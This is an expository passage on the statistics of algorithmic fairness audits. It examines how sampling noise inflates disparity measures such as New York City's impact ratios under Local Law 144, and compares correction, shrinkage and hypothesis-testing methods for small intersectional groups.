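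The researchers also suggest trying other forms of the bootstrap. An auditor could report the corrected estimate from the original sample and use the double-corrected bootstrap only for the interval around it. Brennan likewise saw no advantage in bootstrapping for the estimate, only for its uncertainty. In 1987, Brennan and colleagues had better results with the jackknife, which leaves out one observation at a time and so never duplicates any. Veroniki and colleagues report that bootstrap intervals in meta-analysis often miss their nominal coverage. That finding may not apply here, because those methods resample whole studies or simulate new ones, while Lum and colleagues resample people within fixed groups.

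In slides included in the Computing Community Consortium report, Lum adds a task that the paper doesn't mention, finding corrections for other meta-metrics such as the max-min difference. This is harder than correcting the variance because the excess depends on how the true rates are spaced. With 100 groups of 50 and equal true rates of 80%, the excess is about 28 points. If one group's true rate is far above the rest and another's is far below, it is close to zero. An auditor would need to know the true rates to decide how much to subtract.

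## Audit practice: software, New York's hiring law and rival methods

Audit software calculates several of the summaries that Lum and colleagues criticise. One of these is the max-min ratio, and New York City now requires a closely related measure in audits of hiring tools. The paper discusses the software but not the city's rules. The city passed its law in 2021 but issued the final rules in April 2023, almost a year after the paper appeared, so applying the paper's argument to them is an inference.

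### Audit software

In 2022, Lum and colleagues listed twelve open-source fairness tools and found that most could compare only two groups. Google's Fairness Indicators could handle more, but users had to judge the disparities from bar charts or tables. Fairlearn and LinkedIn's LiFT could summarize disparities across many groups in a single number, but neither reported how uncertain that number was.

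Fairlearn's developers have since filled part of that gap with a bootstrap for the toolkit's main audit function, which they announced in the release note for *v0.10.0*. It gives intervals for every group rate, difference and ratio. Lum and colleagues resample within each group, but Fairlearn resamples the whole dataset, so group sizes vary between draws.

Fairlearn's *Confidence Interval Estimation*, the current guide to this feature, warns that splitting data into groups makes noise worse, that noise accumulates in differences and ratios, and that some intersectional groups may be tiny or empty. It adds that overlapping intervals don't prove equality and that more resampling cannot make up for an unrepresentative sample. It doesn't mention that noise pushes these differences and ratios towards inequality on average, and it offers no correction for this effect.

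This matters because the bootstrap adds its own noise. In the earlier example of 100 equally well-served groups of 50, the observed gap between the best and worst groups averages 28 percentage points. By the same normal approximation, the gap in bootstrap samples would average about 40 points, so the interval would lie around 40 even though the true gap is zero. The guide advises users to check an interval's width and consider whether they need more data, but the width would not reveal this problem because the whole interval is too high.

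### The impact ratio

New York's Local Law 144 applies to software that scores, ranks or classifies job applicants, or employees up for promotion, if the employer gives its output enough weight in the decision. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* sets out the calculation the auditor must make.

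For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates an impact ratio by dividing each category's selection rate by the rate of the most selected category. For a tool that scores people, the auditor does the same with the share of each category that scored above the median of the whole sample. Auditors must report ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and for the intersections of the two (14 groups in the city's examples). The rules don't require confidence intervals or significance tests.

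The law sets no minimum ratio. But under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US federal employment law, a ratio below 0.8 can lead regulators to ask an employer for a justification.

The most selected category is the one with the highest observed rate, and that rate is often high partly by chance. Dividing by it lowers the other categories' ratios. The table shows the expected results for a tool that selects half the applicants in each of 14 equally large groups. Neither Lum and colleagues nor the city made this calculation, which treats the errors as normally distributed.

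| People per group | Highest rate | Lowest rate | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 62% | 38% | 0.61 |
| 200 | 56% | 44% | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 53% | 47% | 0.90 |

With 50 people per group, about six of the 14 groups would fall below four-fifths on average, although the tool treats them all alike. Even with 1,000 people per group, the lowest ratio would be about 0.62 if the tool selected only 5% of applicants, because a ratio of two small rates is very sensitive to chance.

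### The city's own examples

The city illustrates its rules with two invented audits. The first covers a tool that selects applicants for interviews. Only one intersectional group in that audit, Native American women, has a ratio below 0.8. Their ratio is 0.789, based on 7 selections among 17 applicants, and one more selection would have raised it to 0.90.

The employer would have to publish the counts for every group, so anyone could apply Lum and colleagues' correction to them. For the 14 intersectional groups in this example, the observed variance of the selection rates is 0.0013 and their average sampling variance is 0.0034. Subtracting the second from the first gives a negative number, so the corrected estimate is set to zero. About two thirds of the sampling variance comes from the three smallest groups, with 17, 24 and 32 applicants.

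But a zero for the whole table can hide a gap worth examining. The tool selected 52% of white men and 42% of Black men, and both groups have more than 200 applicants. If the auditor had chosen in advance to compare these two groups, the gap of about two and a half standard errors would be hard to attribute to chance.

The city's second example is a tool that scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Ten of the 14 intersectional groups have ratios below 0.8. The lowest is 0.33, for Asian women, whose scoring rate is 25% against a highest rate of 75%. An auditor should expect a gap this large even from a tool with no true disparities. If every group had a true rate of 50%, the most likely highest rate in groups of these sizes would be 75% and the most likely lowest rate 25%.

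### Leaving out small groups

The city's final rules let auditors leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The published summary must give the auditor's reason, the number of applicants in the category and their selection or scoring rate, so readers can still work out the missing ratio.

A minimum number of people would be a better guide to reliability than a percentage. In the culture-fit example, two groups have only four members each, but the auditor has to include them because each makes up 2.4% of the applicants. In an audit of 100,000 applicants, the auditor could leave out a group of 1,900, even though its selection rate has a standard error of at most 1.2 percentage points.

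In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2024), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino of Eticas, a company that sells audit software, looked at which groups the exclusion could affect. In the 2020 census, Native American women and men each made up about 0.1% of New York City's population, and Pacific Islander women and men about 0.02% each. Women and men of two or more races also fell below 2% when counted separately. The researchers want the city to abolish the exclusion because it can remove the people the law is meant to protect.

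However, their figures describe residents, and an employer's applicants may be a different mix. Their claim that the law "systematically excludes" these groups is also too strong, since auditors may choose to keep them and must report their rates either way.

Evidence from real audits supports the same conclusion. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports, 13 of them distinct. Employers had left out 20% of the impact ratios on the grounds that the groups were too small, and most of the missing ratios were for Indigenous groups.

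Auditors have other ways to deal with small samples. The city lets them pool data from several employers that use the same tool, which makes each group larger but can hide a problem at one employer. They may also use test data if there isn't enough historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, though the rules don't define that term.

### Few low ratios in published audits

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits that the students found were below 0.8. If noise pushes ratios down, many more should have been low. Large pooled datasets may explain part of this, and so may the removal of small groups, whose ratios vary most.

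Selective publication is another likely reason. Auditors told researchers for a companion study that many tools, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule, and several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. An employer with a low ratio has the same motive to withhold the audit whether the cause is discrimination or chance. The published reports therefore can't show how often New York's method raises false alarms.

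One auditor interviewed for *Auditing Work* (2024), a study based on conversations with 16 experts and practitioners, objected to using the most favoured group as the reference. Traditionally, auditors chose the groups to compare before looking at the data. The interviewee said that choosing them afterwards sends the test's statistical validity "out the window", which is close to Lum and colleagues' argument.

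### Estimating every group

A single summary of the disparities between groups, corrected or not, does not identify which group has the problem, as the comparison between white and Black men in the city's first example shows. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) estimate the rate of every group, using information from related groups to make the estimates for small groups less noisy.

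Herlihy and colleagues test their method on a model that predicts which diabetes patients will return to hospital within 30 days. They divide an evaluation sample of 5,000 patients into 32 groups by race, age and gender. Nearly half of the groups have fewer than 25 people, and only six patients are Hispanic women over 80. The usual method estimates the model's performance for those women from the six cases alone. Their method also uses data on women, Hispanic patients and people over 80 in general.

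1. They describe each group's rate as a common baseline plus adjustments for its race, age and gender, for clinical facts such as earlier hospital stays, and for the particular combination that defines the group.
2. They fit the adjustments to the observed rates, giving more weight to groups with less sampling variance.
3. A penalty shrinks the adjustments and sets many of them to zero. With no penalty, the method returns the observed rates. With a very large one, every group gets the same rate.
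4. They choose the penalty by cross-validation, which means testing different values on data held back from the fitting.

To check the results, they treated the rates in a set of 73,988 hospital admissions as the true rates and drew 20 samples of 5,000 from it. Their estimates were much more accurate than the rates observed in the samples, especially for small groups. The intervals were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and still contained the true rate about as often as they should.

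Herlihy and colleagues deliberately accept some statistical bias in each group's estimate in return for a large reduction in variance, while Lum and colleagues try to remove bias from a single summary of the differences between groups. The shrinkage that reduces variance can also hide a failure specific to one small group. If a model works for women and for Hispanic patients but not for elderly Hispanic women, six cases from that last group may be too few for the estimate to show the failure despite the penalty.

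The two approaches also overlap. Empirical Bayes, which Herlihy and colleagues found about as accurate as their own method, estimates the between-group variance much as Lum and colleagues do. It then moves each observed rate towards the average by an amount that depends on that variance. If the between-group variance is 0.0025 and average accuracy is 80%, a group of 10 with an observed accuracy of 60% gets an estimate of about 77%, while a group of 1,000 with the same observed accuracy gets about 61%. An auditor could report the variance as the summary and also use it to improve the group estimates.

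Better estimates do not make up for too little data in an audit. Herlihy and colleagues detected no differences between groups in the false negative rate, but because the intervals were so wide, Herlihy and colleagues called the result inconclusive and warned against reading it as evidence of equality. The same caution applies to the racial groups in Lum and colleagues' census example.

### Testing each group

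Regulators and companies often want a decision more than an estimate. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) test whether the gap between each group's selection rate and everyone else's is larger than chance would explain. Comparing each group with everyone else avoids a distortion in the impact ratio, which uses the group with the highest selection rate as its reference even if that rate is high by chance.

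If the group and the rest of the sample each contain at least 30 selected and 30 unselected people, they use a Wald test, which divides the gap in selection rates by its standard error. Otherwise, they use a Bayesian method that starts with all combinations of rates as equally plausible, then uses the observed counts to produce an interval for the gap. If the interval excludes zero, they count the group as treated unequally.

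Ferrara and colleagues compared this with a fixed limit of 10 percentage points on the Adult data and on records from COMPAS, a widely studied tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The fixed limit flagged some small groups whose gaps could easily be due to chance and missed smaller but clear gaps in large groups. For some small groups, the result also changed depending on how the data were randomly split into training and test sets.

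The method's most useful result may be a chart showing when a group is too small to judge. If a model rejects half of all people, a group of 10 needs at least nine rejections before the test finds a disadvantage. If the model rejects 90%, the smallest group that can show a disadvantage has 35 members, and all of them must be rejected. Hiring tools often reject most applicants. At a 90% rejection rate, the groups of 17, 24 and 32 in the city's first example could never show a significant disadvantage, even if the tool rejected everyone in them. In his doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) calls this the resolution limit of fairness.

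Findings of "no significant violation" and findings of a violation are therefore both easy to misread. The procedure tests every group at the same 5% level, so an audit of 40 large groups with no disparities would falsely flag about two of them on average. Lum and colleagues' single summary avoids the problem of many tests, but it doesn't show which groups need help.

Even a careful audit's verdict can change when the result is close to the limit. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, repeated fairness audits with the same records and decision thresholds but changed how the computer carried out the model's arithmetic. In an audit by sex that allowed a gap of 5 percentage points in selection rates, one language model failed with a gap of 5.7 points, then passed with 4.2 after a switch to lower-precision numbers. Whenever a verdict changed, the sampling interval had already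 included the limit, so publishing the interval would have shown that the verdict was uncertain.

### Choosing an acceptable gap

A test against zero has the opposite weakness in very large samples, where even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, therefore test whether a gap exceeds a tolerance that the auditor sets in advance. The auditor must also decide beforehand which direction counts as harmful.

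For a formal finding against a company, Tang and colleagues offer a test with at most a 5% chance of wrongly declaring a violation. For early screening, where missing a harmful gap may be worse than a false alarm, they offer more sensitive tests.

Their simulations show how much the choice of test matters. They divided 1,000 people into 26 groups and set the tolerance at a quarter of a standard deviation. When half the groups had disparities of twice the tolerance, the formal test found only 19% of those groups, and the most sensitive screening test found 58%. But when every group was exactly at the tolerance, so none violated it, that screening test wrongly flagged at least one group in 90% of runs, compared with 5% for the formal test.

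They also applied the method to 2,174 defendants whom COMPAS had labelled high-risk, to test whether that label was correct more often for Black than for white defendants. They found with 90% confidence that the difference was at least 2.51 percentage points, which exceeds a tolerance of 1 point but not one of 3. This lower bound is probably somewhat too high, because the calculation treats the rate among white defendants as exact, even though it was estimated from the same limited sample.

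Lum and colleagues worry mostly about false alarms, but for a public regulator looking for discrimination, a missed harm could be worse. Neither their correction nor an interval for the variance settles which error matters more or how much variance is acceptable. Setting a tolerance forces the auditor to answer both questions openly, but companies can then lobby over the tolerance.

### Uptake of the paper

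Slides in the Computing Community Consortium's 2023 report presented the problem and the correction to researchers in AI and operations research. The later tools and methods described above use other approaches. Fairlearn's guide offers an ordinary bootstrap. Herlihy and colleagues compared their method with four others, none of which was the double-corrected estimate. Ferrara and colleagues cite a later paper on intersectional groups that Lum co-wrote, but not the 2022 paper. Ghosh and colleagues, including Lum, used uncorrected group averages in their 2024 study of Twitter. These examples do not replace a citation count, and some of the methods are meant for questions where a single variance would be of little use.
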